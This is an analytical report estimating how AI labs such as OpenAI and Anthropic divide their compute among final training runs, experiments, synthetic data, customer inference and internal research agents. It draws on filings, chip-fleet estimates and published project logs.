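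By You's calculation, Anthropic's compute spending increases about fourfold a year. It rose from $433 million in the whole of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*, reports that the company has commitments of more than $895 billion, most of it for infrastructure. About $448 billion of that is due before the end of 2030, which averages more than $100 billion a year.

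Some of the recent growth reflects higher prices. Sacra reports that Anthropic blamed a fall in its third-quarter profit margin mainly on $5 billion of short-term compute, which costs more than capacity booked in advance. If the premium was 50%, the same computing would have cost $3.3 billion if booked in advance. If Anthropic rented these chips mainly to meet customer demand, customer inference would take a larger share of its spending than of its chip-hours.

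SpaceX, which rents capacity at its Colossus data centres to Anthropic, went public in June 2026. Susan Hill found in its prospectus that Anthropic was paying $1.25 billion a month. At that rate, a full quarter would cost $3.75 billion, or 38% of Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter. But the rent is the same whether Anthropic uses the chips for training or for customers, so a supplier's revenue can confirm the size of the bill but not how Anthropic divides it.

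### What Anthropic's final runs may have cost

Nobody has published a final-run share for Anthropic, but a few remarks by the company allow a rough check. In early 2025 it told Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train and that future models would be much bigger (Mollick's note, quoted in Willison 2025). If the figure was $40 million, the run cost about 1% of what Anthropic spent on development compute in 2025. The comparison is loose because the company released the model in February 2025 and probably paid for much of its training in 2024.

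Anthropic's chief science officer said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that this figure includes post-training.

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s would cost about $160 million at 35% utilization and $2 per chip-hour, or less than 3% of the $6 billion. Anthropic would have had to release about 19 models of that size in six months for final runs to use half of its development compute. At 10% utilization, which is realistic for a run dominated by reinforcement learning, each model would cost about $560 million, and five or six would use half.

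The word "most" also leaves out the models that add the most to the total. In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov points out that the statement is compatible with larger runs for Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable models. A single run of 10²⁷ FLOP would cost $1.6 billion on the more favourable assumptions. Final runs were probably a minority of Anthropic's development spending in 2026, but the evidence is weaker than for OpenAI in 2024 because it doesn't cover the largest models.

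### The companies compared

The table includes both sets of figures for MiniMax and Z.ai because the periods differ.

| Company | Period | Development compute | Customer inference | Final-run share | Source of the spending figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 9.6% | Leaked investor documents |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | Not estimated | 22.6% | Prospectus, via Denain and Wu |
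| MiniMax | January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | Not estimated | Prospectus, via Epoch AI |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | Not estimated | 12.3% | Prospectus, via Denain and Wu |
| Z.ai | January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | Not estimated | Prospectus, via Epoch AI |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | Not estimated | Press reports, via Epoch AI |
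| Anthropic | January to June 2026 | Over $4.5 billion, perhaps $6 billion | Under $3 billion | Not estimated | S-1, via Sacra and Downing |

Development took more than half of compute spending in every case where both development and inference amounts are available, with shares ranging from 60% at Anthropic in 2025 to 95% at Z.ai. This range reflects differences in how much the companies sell more than differences in how they do research. Z.ai had $27 million of revenue in the half-year, so it had few customer requests to pay for. A lab's accounts also show no inference cost for models it sells to run on customers' own servers.

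### What the accounting categories hide

An income statement separates cost of revenue from research and development, but accounting rules leave room for judgement about which category some costs belong in. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* stresses that the company preparing the filing makes that decision.

Free users are the clearest example. They use the same chips as paying customers but bring in no subscription revenue, so a lab might record their inference as cost of revenue, as marketing, or even as research if it trains on their conversations. Suppose a lab spends $6 billion of its compute budget on development, $2.5 billion on paying customers and $1.5 billion on free users. Research and development will appear to take 75% of its compute if it counts free users as research, and 60% otherwise. Serving customers will appear to take 40% if it counts free users under cost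 of revenue, and 25% otherwise. Without knowing how Anthropic defined its "less than a third", we can't tell whether that figure includes free users.

Shared chips raise a similar problem. A cluster might cost $100 million a month, with customers using 60% of the chips by day and 20% by night, and researchers using the rest. Dividing the bill by hours of use would assign 40% of it to serving customers. A company could instead assign 60% to serving customers, arguing that it must rent enough chips for the daytime peak. Development would cost $60 million under the first method and $40 million under the second, although the chips did the same work.

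A lab that buys chips instead of renting them spreads the purchase price over several years in its accounts. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to operate. If its owner spread the $38 billion evenly over five years, it would report costs of $8.5 billion a year, including operation, even though it had spent nearly all the money before the first training run. Moving from renting to owning could therefore change a lab's reported development spending even if its research stayed the same.

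Anthropic's S-1 charts its quarterly revenue against its compute costs, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarizes as revenue outrunning compute. Sacra puts revenue at 2.08 times compute and infrastructure expense in the second quarter and 1.72 times in the third. It warns against reading this ratio as a gross margin, because the expense includes more than serving customers. In the second quarter, this expense equaled 48% of revenue. If less than a third of it went to serving customers, that share was less than 16% of revenue.

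Net losses are even less informative about compute. Rubio-Licht attributes Anthropic's third-quarter net loss of $23.3 billion largely to computing costs, but total compute costs for the quarter were under $10 billion. Sacra puts the operating loss at $567 million, so nearly all of the net loss must have come from non-operating items.

No AI company is known to have reported final training runs separately from experiments in a filing. Accounting rules give companies little reason to, since both count as research and development and investors can judge the total without the breakdown. Anthropic's voluntary disclosure for one week in July 2026 doesn't separate them either. EconoTimes reports that about 6% of the company's R&D compute that week went to safety work and about 12% to research led by AI.

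Dean and Larsen want such allocations to appear in financial filings, where misreporting would carry legal liability. They propose a report every two weeks, checked by an outside auditor, that would separate customer inference from research and divide research by whether it makes models more capable. A final training run and a failed experiment would usually both count as capabilities research, so the published percentages would not reveal the final run's share. The private records behind them could reveal it, because each entry would list the chip-hours a job used, when it ran, and the code and data involved.

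## Counting chip-hours instead of dollars: chip fleets and development logs

No frontier lab publishes job-by-job records like those Dean and Larsen propose, so outsiders have to use rougher measures. They can estimate how many chips a lab has and compare the fleet's compute over a year with that of the lab's largest final runs. They can also look at smaller developers that have published the compute used for a whole project.

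### Estimating the fleets

Epoch AI counts the chips that a lab can use for research, training and inference, whether the lab owns or rents them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes a separate calculation for each lab, because the labs have disclosed different information.

OpenAI has disclosed that the data centres it uses had 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. How much computing this power supports depends on the type of chip. An H100 draws about 1,450 watts, counting its server and its share of other computing equipment. Nvidia's newer GB200 draws about 2,090 watts but has 2.53 times the peak speed. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts would support 1.3 million H100-equivalents if all its chips were H100s, and 2.3 million if they were all GB200s. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's new chips each year matched the mix Nvidia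 was selling, with a delay of about one quarter for installation, and estimates 1.74 million. A second calculation, from OpenAI's reported cloud spending, gives 1.64 million. Both figures probably leave out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) suggests these might add about 25%.

Anthropic's figure rests on weaker evidence, a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. Other evidence suggests a fleet of about that size. The Trainium2 chips at the Indiana campus Amazon built for Anthropic are equivalent to about 470,000 H100s, and Anthropic also rents many chips elsewhere. Its spending is harder to reconcile with the memo, because Anthropic spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025 but supposedly had 74% as much power at the end of the year. It may have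 paid less for its chips or added many of them late in the year.

SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, has the narrowest range. Its parent company, SpaceX, has published chip counts for its two Colossus data centres near Memphis, so the main unknowns are how much of the second site was running by December and how much capacity the lab rented elsewhere.

| Lab | Median, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Top of range ÷ bottom |
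|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 | 1.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 | 2.5 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 | 2.0 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 | 2.7 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 | 1.3 |

These medians come from Epoch AI's announcement of the estimates. The documentation gives a slightly higher one for SpaceXAI, 635,000.

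### Why Google DeepMind and Meta are the least certain

Google and Meta own far more chips than their AI labs use, and neither company publishes its lab's share. Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that 3.4 million of these were running, with the rest in transit, in storage or awaiting installation. According to Google's finance chief, about half of the company's machine-learning compute served its cloud business that year.

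DeepMind's models use part of each half. Google Cloud sells businesses access to Gemini, DeepMind's main model, but it also rents chips to outsiders such as Anthropic. The other half covers DeepMind's research and the consumer version of Gemini, along with advertising, search and Google's other products. Epoch AI's central guesses are that DeepMind accounts for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half:

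3.42 million × (0.50 × 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.57) ≈ 1.6 million

The result falls to about 1.0 million with the low guesses of 20% and 40%, and rises to 2.4 million with the high guesses of 60% and 80%. Varying these two guesses alone therefore produces nearly the whole published range.

Outside evidence doesn't narrow them much. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimated that about 40% of all Google's compute went to training at DeepMind. Epoch AI points out that this is hard to reconcile with the finance chief's statement. Training belongs in the internal half, so training and consumer Gemini together could use up that half and leave nothing for advertising and search.

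Meta has the same problem with its recommender systems, the models that choose posts and advertisements for its users. It had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI thinks between 33% and 80% of them served the AI lab, a range it calls "vibe-sy". Meta had also signed large contracts for cloud capacity, but Epoch AI thinks there is a 25% chance that none of it was in use by December.

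At both companies, it is also unclear what should count as the lab's work. For example, a DeepMind researcher may improve a method that Google then uses to rank advertisements. Even if the companies disclosed better chip numbers, analysts would still have to decide whether to count that research as frontier AI.

### What OpenAI's chips could compute in a year

Running for a year at 30% utilization, OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could perform:

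1.7 million chips × 989 trillion FLOP per second × 0.30 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP

The 989 trillion figure is an H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Using its 8-bit peak, which is twice as high, would double the result. The 30% is an assumption, since Epoch AI counts available chips and doesn't model how heavily they are used.

Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about 6% of what OpenAI's fleet could perform in 2025, if the fleet grew at a steady rate. OpenAI began the year with about 386,000 H100-equivalents and would have averaged about 900,000, enough for about 8.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The share falls to 3% if the fleet's later, larger size is used for the whole year. With the average of 900,000, OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion comes to about $2.07 per chip-hour, a plausible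 price.

Roughly half of OpenAI's compute went to development in 2025, or about 4.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP on these assumptions. A training run the size of Grok 4's would have taken 12% of that, or about 17% if OpenAI's fleet was at the low end of Epoch AI's range.

OpenAI's largest known runs were probably smaller. The midpoints of Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4.5 (63,000 chips for 122 days) imply about 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 35% utilization. GPT-5 probably took less, which would put its final run at no more than about 6% of the year's development compute. The other models OpenAI released in 2025 would together have needed about eight times that limit for final runs to reach half of development compute.

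Calculations like these put an upper limit on the final-run share, provided that the list of runs is complete and their sizes are roughly right. They don't show how a lab used the rest of its chip-hours, some of which may have sat idle. Meta trained Llama 4 Behemoth on 32,000 H100s and never released it, so the run counts as an experiment here. Those chips equalled about 13% of what Epoch AI estimates Meta's AI lab had at the end of 2024. Meta disclosed the run, which a count of its chips would not have revealed.

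The upper limit is much less restrictive for a lab with fewer chips. xAI had about 203,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, which could perform about 1.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year at 30% utilization. Training Grok 4 would have taken about 26% of that, and a larger share of development compute, because some of xAI's chips were serving customers. This comparison is rough because the fleet grew during 2025, but a small share at OpenAI doesn't imply a small share at a lab that trains equally large models with far fewer chips.

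### Rechecking the 10% estimate for 2024

The fleet figures can also be used to check the estimate that final runs took about 10% of OpenAI's development spending in 2024. OpenAI's fleet grew from about 103,000 to 386,000 H100-equivalents that year. If it grew at a constant percentage rate, it averaged about 214,000, which gives 1.9 billion chip-hours for the year. If development took the same share of chip-hours as of spending, about 74%, it used 1.4 billion chip-hours.

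At Epoch AI's middle price of $2.12 per chip-hour, final runs costing $480 million used about 226 million chip-hours. That was about 16% of development compute measured in chip-hours, compared with 9.6% measured in dollars.

The two results differ because of prices. Dividing OpenAI's $6.8 billion of compute spending by 1.9 billion chip-hours gives about $3.60 per hour, far more than the market price Epoch AI used for the final runs. OpenAI may have paid above the market rate or rented many older chips that cost more for the same peak speed. The fleet estimate may also be too low. Epoch AI's alternative calculation from cloud spending gives 506,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, which would lower the share to about 14%.

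The 10% figure may therefore be somewhat low, but final runs still account for a minority of development compute. Even if its chip count and duration were both at the top of their ranges, GPT-4.5's final run would have used 396 million chip-hours, or 29% of the total.

### Projects that published their whole compute

An early attempt to account for a whole language-model project covered BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model. More than a thousand researchers built it on a French public supercomputer during a year-long workshop called BigScience. In *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*, Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023) put the final run at 1.08 million hours on Nvidia A100 chips over 118 days. *BLOOM* (2022), the paper that introduced the model, attributes about 37% of the project's computing emissions to this run and the remaining 63% to intermediate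 training runs, evaluation and other work.

The 37% is a share of carbon emissions. It should be close to the share of energy, since the work ran on one supercomputer, but it is a less precise estimate of the share of chip-hours. If a chip-hour of other work caused the same emissions as a chip-hour of the final run, the whole project used about 2.9 million chip-hours.

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute that publishes its models in full, has done this accounting twice. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) covers the institute's OLMo models up to 13 billion parameters. The researchers logged the power draw of one server in each run at sub-second intervals and scaled it up to the rest. Development took 813 runs and used 459 megawatt-hours, while full training of the models used 913 megawatt-hours.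 Final runs therefore used 67% of the total, or 60% if the six models the institute never released are counted as experiments.

*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* reports a very different split for Olmo 3, the institute's next generation of models. Final runs took 1.49 million of 8.34 million H100-hours, or 17.8%. That total excludes synthetic data, which the institute produced on a different supercomputer with AMD chips. When synthetic data is included and compute on both kinds of chips is measured by energy, final runs account for about 16% of the energy used.

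Moshi, a speech model from the French lab Kyutai, is at the low end for the share of compute spent on final training. Kyutai gave outside researchers the logs of 3,534 training runs, and *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* found that training the final models took less than 4% of the compute. Design and tuning took 71%, debugging and failed runs almost 14%, and ablations and safety analyses 11%. Nearly 89% of the compute went to 13% of the runs. In a project like this, most of the experimental compute could be in runs large enough for an outsider to notice, even though the typical run is small.

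DeepSeek's 2024 technical report on V3 gives 2.788 million H800-hours for the final training run, or about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. This excludes earlier research and ablations, for which the report gives no total, so readers can't calculate the final run's share from it. If the share had matched Olmo 3's 17.8%, the whole project would have cost about $31 million.

| Project | Measure | Final-run share |
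|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | Carbon emissions | 37% |
| OLMo, up to 13 billion parameters | Electricity | 60% to 67% |
| Olmo 3 | H100-hours | 17.8% |
| Olmo 3, with synthetic data | Electricity | 16% |
| Moshi | Chip-hours | Under 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chip-hours, final run only | Unknown |

### Why the logs differ so much

The two Allen Institute results are the most useful to compare, because one organisation produced both with similar methods. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* reports that development grew from about 50% of total compute to 82%. The increase was actually larger, because in the earlier study development used about half as much energy as training, which made it a third of the total.

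*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* attributes the growth to extra training stages, each with its own settings and data to test. The log shows how much testing the later stages needed:

| Stage of Olmo 3 | H100-hours, all runs | Final runs' share |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 4.07 million | 31.5% |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 2.48 million | 2.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.30 million | 7.1% |
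| Preference optimization | 0.07 million | 2.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.41 million | 8.2% |

Mid-training continues pre-training on a smaller, carefully chosen set of texts, and preference optimization trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. Experiments with mid-training and data mixtures alone used 2.42 million chip-hours, compared with 1.49 million for all the final runs combined.

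But extra stages explain only part of the change. Final runs took 31.5% of Olmo 3's pre-training compute, compared with at least 60% of all compute for the earlier models, whose development was mainly pre-training. One likely reason is that the earlier study covered seven released models trained from scratch, and the institute could use some of what it learned from one to train the next. Olmo 3 had only two base models, from which all its variants descend. A lab that trains many similar models after one round of experiments will have a high final-run share even if it experiments a lot.

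The final run's share of compute also depends on how novel the model is. Moshi's developers built a fairly ordinary language model as a starting point, using about 6.5 times the compute of its final run in total, so the final run's share was about 15%. For the main speech model, a new kind of system, the total was about 40 times the final run, a share of 2.5%. Both models came from the same lab and served the same product, so the lab's general habits are unlikely to explain the difference.

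Counting the rollouts in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning as internal inference instead of as part of the final runs would lower the final runs' share only slightly, from 17.8% to 16.9%. The difference could be larger at labs that do much more reinforcement learning.

### Do the logs support the dollar estimates?

Olmo 3's share falls within the 10% to 23% range that Denain and Wu report for OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* takes this as a sign that the pattern is typical of language-model development. The agreement is encouraging because Olmo 3's figure comes from measured chip-hours and the others come from company finances. However, the earlier OLMo models fall far outside that range, so the match could partly be luck.

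A project log covers work on one family of models, while a company's development spending also includes research that never leads to a product and early work on models for later years. A company's final-run share should therefore tend to be lower than the share in its project logs. But a frontier lab's final runs are vastly larger, and its small tests may not grow in proportion, which would raise the final-run share. The lab may also do far more trial runs at close to full size, which could offset this.

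The logs are best read as proof that a large remainder is normal and as a guide to what it may contain, but they can't fill in the missing breakdown for OpenAI or Anthropic. The fleet comparison involves guesswork but is more relevant to frontier labs, and it supports the same general conclusion for OpenAI in both 2024 and 2025.

### From shares of chip-hours to shares of FLOP

Legal thresholds count FLOP, so it matters whether final runs get more arithmetic out of each chip-hour than other development work does. If *s* is the final runs' share of chip-hours and *r* is their utilization divided by that of all other development work, then:

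share of FLOP = *s* × *r* ÷ (*s* × *r* + 1 − *s*)

The table applies this to the main estimates. For the shares of spending, it assumes that all development work cost the same per chip-hour.

| Estimate | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.5 | *r* = 2 | *r* = 3.5 | *r* at which final runs reach half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI 2024, spending | 9.6% | 14% | 18% | 27% | 9.4 |
| OpenAI 2024, chip-hours | 16% | 22% | 28% | 40% | 5.3 |
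| Z.ai, spending | 12.3% | 17% | 22% | 33% | 7.1 |
| Olmo 3, chip-hours | 17.8% | 25% | 30% | 43% | 4.6 |
| MiniMax, spending | 22.6% | 30% | 37% | 51% | 3.4 |

Lower utilization in experiments makes the final runs' share larger in FLOP than in chip-hours. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* wrongly suggests that the gap between final runs and development would be even larger in FLOP.

No lab has published the utilization of its experiments, but Olmo 3's power use is indirect evidence. Development took 82.2% of the chip-hours and 80.9% of the chips' energy, so it drew about 8% less power per chip-hour than the final runs did. Waiting chips draw much less power than working ones. When Morrison and colleagues trained an earlier model, each chip drew over 600 watts while working and just over 100 while the system saved a copy of the model. If Olmo 3's experiments had left their chips idle most of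 the time, the difference in power would probably have been much larger than 8%.

Power is an imperfect guide to utilization, though, because a chip can draw a lot of power while doing little arithmetic. The chips producing Olmo 3's rollouts drew about 600 watts, nearly as much as in pre-training, although inference usually has much lower utilization. Reinforcement learning made up 19% of the chip-hours in development and 8% in the final runs, so the low utilization of rollouts would lower development's average somewhat more. If utilization is 10% for reinforcement learning and 23% for other training, the midpoints of Denain and Wu's main ranges, Olmo 3's final-run share rises only from 17.8% of chip-hours to about 19% of FLOP.

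The utilization gap could be wider at a frontier lab, which may keep chips free so that researchers don't have to wait. Even so, final runs would have needed at least five times the utilization of other development work to perform half of OpenAI's development FLOP in 2024. MiniMax is the exception, since its final runs would need a ratio of only 3.4.

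## How much compute goes to models used inside the lab

No frontier lab appears to publish the share of its compute that goes to internal inference. Income statements combine its cost with that of experiments under research and development, and chip counts don't show which chips are running a researcher's coding agent and which are training a model.

Anthropic's snapshot of one week in July 2026 comes closest to an exception, but press accounts of it conflict. EconoTimes reports that AI-driven research used about 12% of the company's R&D compute. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), reports that safety work took 12% of the compute used for AI-driven research, compared with 6% of all R&D compute. The second account is more likely, because both percentages then measure safety's share. It also implies that AI-driven research used no more than about half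 of R&D compute, since otherwise its safety work alone would have exceeded the company-wide total for safety. Even an exact figure for AI-driven research would combine internal inference with the experiments that agents launch.

Competition helps explain the lack of disclosure. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

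### Why reinforcement learning is mostly inference

Reinforcement learning repeats a short cycle thousands of times. The lab loads the current model onto a group of chips, where it writes several attempts at each problem, one token (a short fragment of text) at a time. Once the attempts are scored, a second group of chips processes them and adjusts the model's weights, and the lab copies the new weights back to the first group.

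For a model with *N* parameters, generating a token takes about 2*N* FLOP, one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Training on a token takes about 6*N*, because the chips must process it and then calculate how each weight should change. If the lab trains the model once on every token the model generates, generation accounts for a quarter of the arithmetic.

Generation takes far more of the chips' time, though. A chip has to reread the model's weights from memory for every new token, while training can process all the tokens of a finished attempt together. The table assumes 5% utilization for generation and 30% for weight updates. It also allows for discarded attempts, because the model can't learn from comparing attempts at a problem if they all succeed or all fail.

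| Attempts used for training | Generation's share of FLOP | Generation's share of chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| All | 25% | 67% |
| Half | 40% | 80% |
| A quarter | 57% | 89% |

The figures in Olmo 3's log are close to those in the first row. Counting rollouts separately from the final runs lowers the final runs' share of the project's chip-hours from 17.8% to 16.9%, which implies that generation took roughly two-thirds of the chip-hours in the final reinforcement learning. A frontier lab could have a very different ratio, since longer attempts and harder problems both increase the amount of generation.

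Reinforcement learning is thus mostly inference when measured in chip-hours or dollars, but often not when measured in FLOP.

### Generating training data

Generating synthetic data outside the reinforcement-learning cycle can take more compute than training on it. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario about rapid AI progress, guessed that OpenAI's GPT-4o generated about 16 tokens for every one worth keeping after search and grading. Generating 16 tokens with a model that has *N* parameters takes about 32*N* FLOP, and training a model of the same size once on the token that is kept takes 6*N*, so generating the data would take more than five times as much compute as training on it.

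In the Olmo 3 project, final runs used 19.1% of the energy excluding synthetic data generation and about 16% including it. The difference implies that generating the data used about 16% of the total (14% to 19%, allowing for rounding), roughly as much as all the final runs. A frontier lab could devote a smaller share to synthetic data if it reused the same text for many models, or a larger one if it filtered more strictly.

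### What Anthropic measures

Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, with published figures ranging from 80% (The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*) to more than 90% (The Decoder). Yet Anthropic estimates in its August 2026 risk report that AI assistance makes its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast (summarised in Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026).

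Anthropic has also tried to measure the automation of research work more broadly. Its staff collected about 15,000 tasks from July's internal work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task. A separate Claude model then graded how automated each was on a scale devised by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous). At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.

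By this estimate, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work involved at least collaboration with AI, and none was fully autonomous. Claude both investigated and graded the tasks, so outside evaluators would need to check the results. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access to its internal data to do this.

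The share of a lab's work or code that AI produces doesn't show what share of its compute goes to internal inference. Suppose an agent uses $50 of inference to write the code for a training experiment, which then runs on 500 chips for ten hours at $2 per chip-hour, or $10,000 in total. AI wrote all of the code, but inference accounted for about 0.5% of the compute bill. An agent can also use a lot of inference to produce very little code, for example when it reads an enormous codebase to find a bug and fixes it by changing one line.

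Agents may increase the compute that goes to experiments. OpenAI reports that experiments per active experimenter rose through the year to a record in August 2026, and that the rise correlated with use of its coding agent, Codex. The company's supply of compute also grew, so the agents may not be the main cause.

### What OpenAI's research agents cost

OpenAI reports that in mid-August the median member of its research organisation used more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and the top tenth of users each used more than $7,000. The organisation's agents ran for a combined 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the staff's working time.

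These figures imply an average of at least $940 a day, which is what it would be if the bottom half used nothing, the next 40% used $600 each and the top tenth used $7,000 each. If use followed a log-normal distribution, the average would be about $3,800, because a few very heavy users would account for much of the total.

If the research organisation had 2,000 members, a figure chosen only for illustration, its agents would use between $1.9 million and $7.5 million of inference a day. OpenAI's planned $50 billion of compute spending for 2026 averages $137 million a day, so research agents would account for between 1.4% and 5.5% of it. Inference probably costs OpenAI less than it charges customers, which would lower the range. But the data omit some agent use, and the estimate excludes evaluation, synthetic data and agents in other departments.

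Mid-August is also not representative of the rest of the year. Tunguz, an investor who analysed OpenAI's chart, puts the median at only $14 a day in late March. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the median researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025.

Emberson estimates in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that the dollar value of this use was recently doubling about once a month. If OpenAI's total compute stayed the same, three more doublings would raise its share of compute from 1.4–5.5% to 11–44%. At that pace, agents would soon have to take compute from other work, or their growth would have to slow.

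### One team of a hundred agents

Peter Steinberger, an OpenAI engineer, ran 100 Codex agents for 30 days to work on OpenClaw, the open-source agent he created. The agents reviewed proposed code changes, looked for security flaws and wrote fixes. daily.dev's *Peter Steinberger's 100 AI agents racked up $1.3 million in OpenAI tokens* reports that the agents used 603 billion tokens in 7.6 million requests. OpenAI covered the $1.3 million cost as a research investment, although OpenClaw is arguably an outside project.

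At $50 billion a year, OpenAI spends about $4.1 billion on compute in 30 days, so the agents' bill was about 0.03% of the total:

$1.3 million ÷ $4.1 billion ≈ 0.0003

If half of OpenAI's compute goes to development, as it did in 2025, the bill was about 0.06% of development spending. Using a tenth of the company's compute would have taken more than 300 teams of this size, or over 30,000 agents.

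Estimating the share in chip-hours gives a similar result. At $2 per chip-hour, $1.3 million would rent about 900 H100s for 30 days, or 0.05% of the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The agents probably used fewer chips than that, because the bill reflects retail prices and much of it was a premium for a faster setting called Fast Mode. Without Fast Mode, the bill would have been about $300,000.

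The same project allows a very rough estimate for Anthropic. In August, the company's automated monitoring analysed more than a billion agent decisions on its systems. Steinberger's agents cost about 17 cents per request, or 4 cents without Fast Mode. If one decision corresponds to one request and Claude costs about the same to run, a billion decisions would cost between $40 million and $170 million, or 1% to 5% of Anthropic's average monthly compute bill in the third quarter. The first assumption is weak because an agent may take several actions after one request. The count may also omit some of the company's agents.

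### The AI 2027 compute forecast

In April 2025, Dean forecast how a leading lab would divide its compute among all its main uses, assuming for illustration that OpenAI would remain the leader. He called this part of the forecast a "best guess". His figures are shares of the lab's total compute, including compute for customers.

| Use | 2024 | 2026 | Late 2027 | Comparable evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
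| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 20% | Final runs were about 7% of OpenAI's 2024 spending |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 22% | About 16% of Olmo 3's energy |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 35% | No separate figure from a frontier lab |
| Research automation | 1% | 4% | 6% | Perhaps 1.4% to 5.5% at OpenAI in August 2026 |
| Customers | 33% | 28% | 13% | About half at OpenAI in 2025, under a third at Anthropic in early 2026 |
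| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 4% | No separate figure from a frontier lab |

"Research automation" means running the AI assistants and agents themselves, and Dean's figure of 4% for 2026 looks reasonable so far. For 2027, he kept the share of compute at 6% even in a scenario where AI does nearly all the research, reasoning that more AI researchers would be of little use without chips for their experiments.

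His guess for training is harder to reconcile with later evidence. If training runs took 40% of total compute, they would take 56% of the compute not used for customers. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 10% to 23% of development compute at three companies. Part of the gap is probably due to different definitions, because his training category may include trial runs and unreleased models.

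But the forecast's details also suggest a lower number. For 2024, Dean described one pre-training run on 100,000 H100s for four months, and reinforcement learning on an average of 100,000 H100s for two and a half months. Together these would use only about 22% of a fleet of 250,000 H100s over the year. The remaining 18 percentage points could be experiments counted in another category, in which case his 4% for experiments is much too low.

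OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026, more than Dean forecast in either of his tables ($30 billion in one and $40 billion in the other). He expected the amount he forecast to pay for an average of 4 million H100-equivalents. At roughly $2.07 per chip-hour, the rate implied by OpenAI's 2025 spending, $50 billion would rent only about 2.8 million for a year.

The forecast also predicted that the leading lab would finish a training run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in February 2026. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than a fortieth of that (10²⁶ FLOP) to train, although its largest models may be exceptions.

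### Does internal inference exceed final training runs?

Whether internal inference uses more compute than final training runs depends on what counts as internal inference. If it means only agents used by staff, there isn't enough evidence to say that it did over 2026 as a whole. Final runs took about 7% of OpenAI's total compute spending in 2024, and would have taken about 3% in 2025 if they had cost the same. The estimated share for research agents in mid-August, 1.4% to 5.5%, overlaps with that range, but their use was about 40 times lower in late March. Agents could have overtaken final runs later in the year if their use kept doubling, unless the final runs for new models such as GPT-6 were also much larger.

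The claim is plausible if synthetic data and evaluation are included. For Olmo 3, generating synthetic data alone took roughly as much compute as the final runs. Leaked accounts also suggest that OpenAI recorded at least $2 billion of inference as research and development in 2025, about four times the estimated cost of its 2024 final runs. This is the most direct evidence about a frontier lab, but it depends on an uncertain comparison of two leaks.

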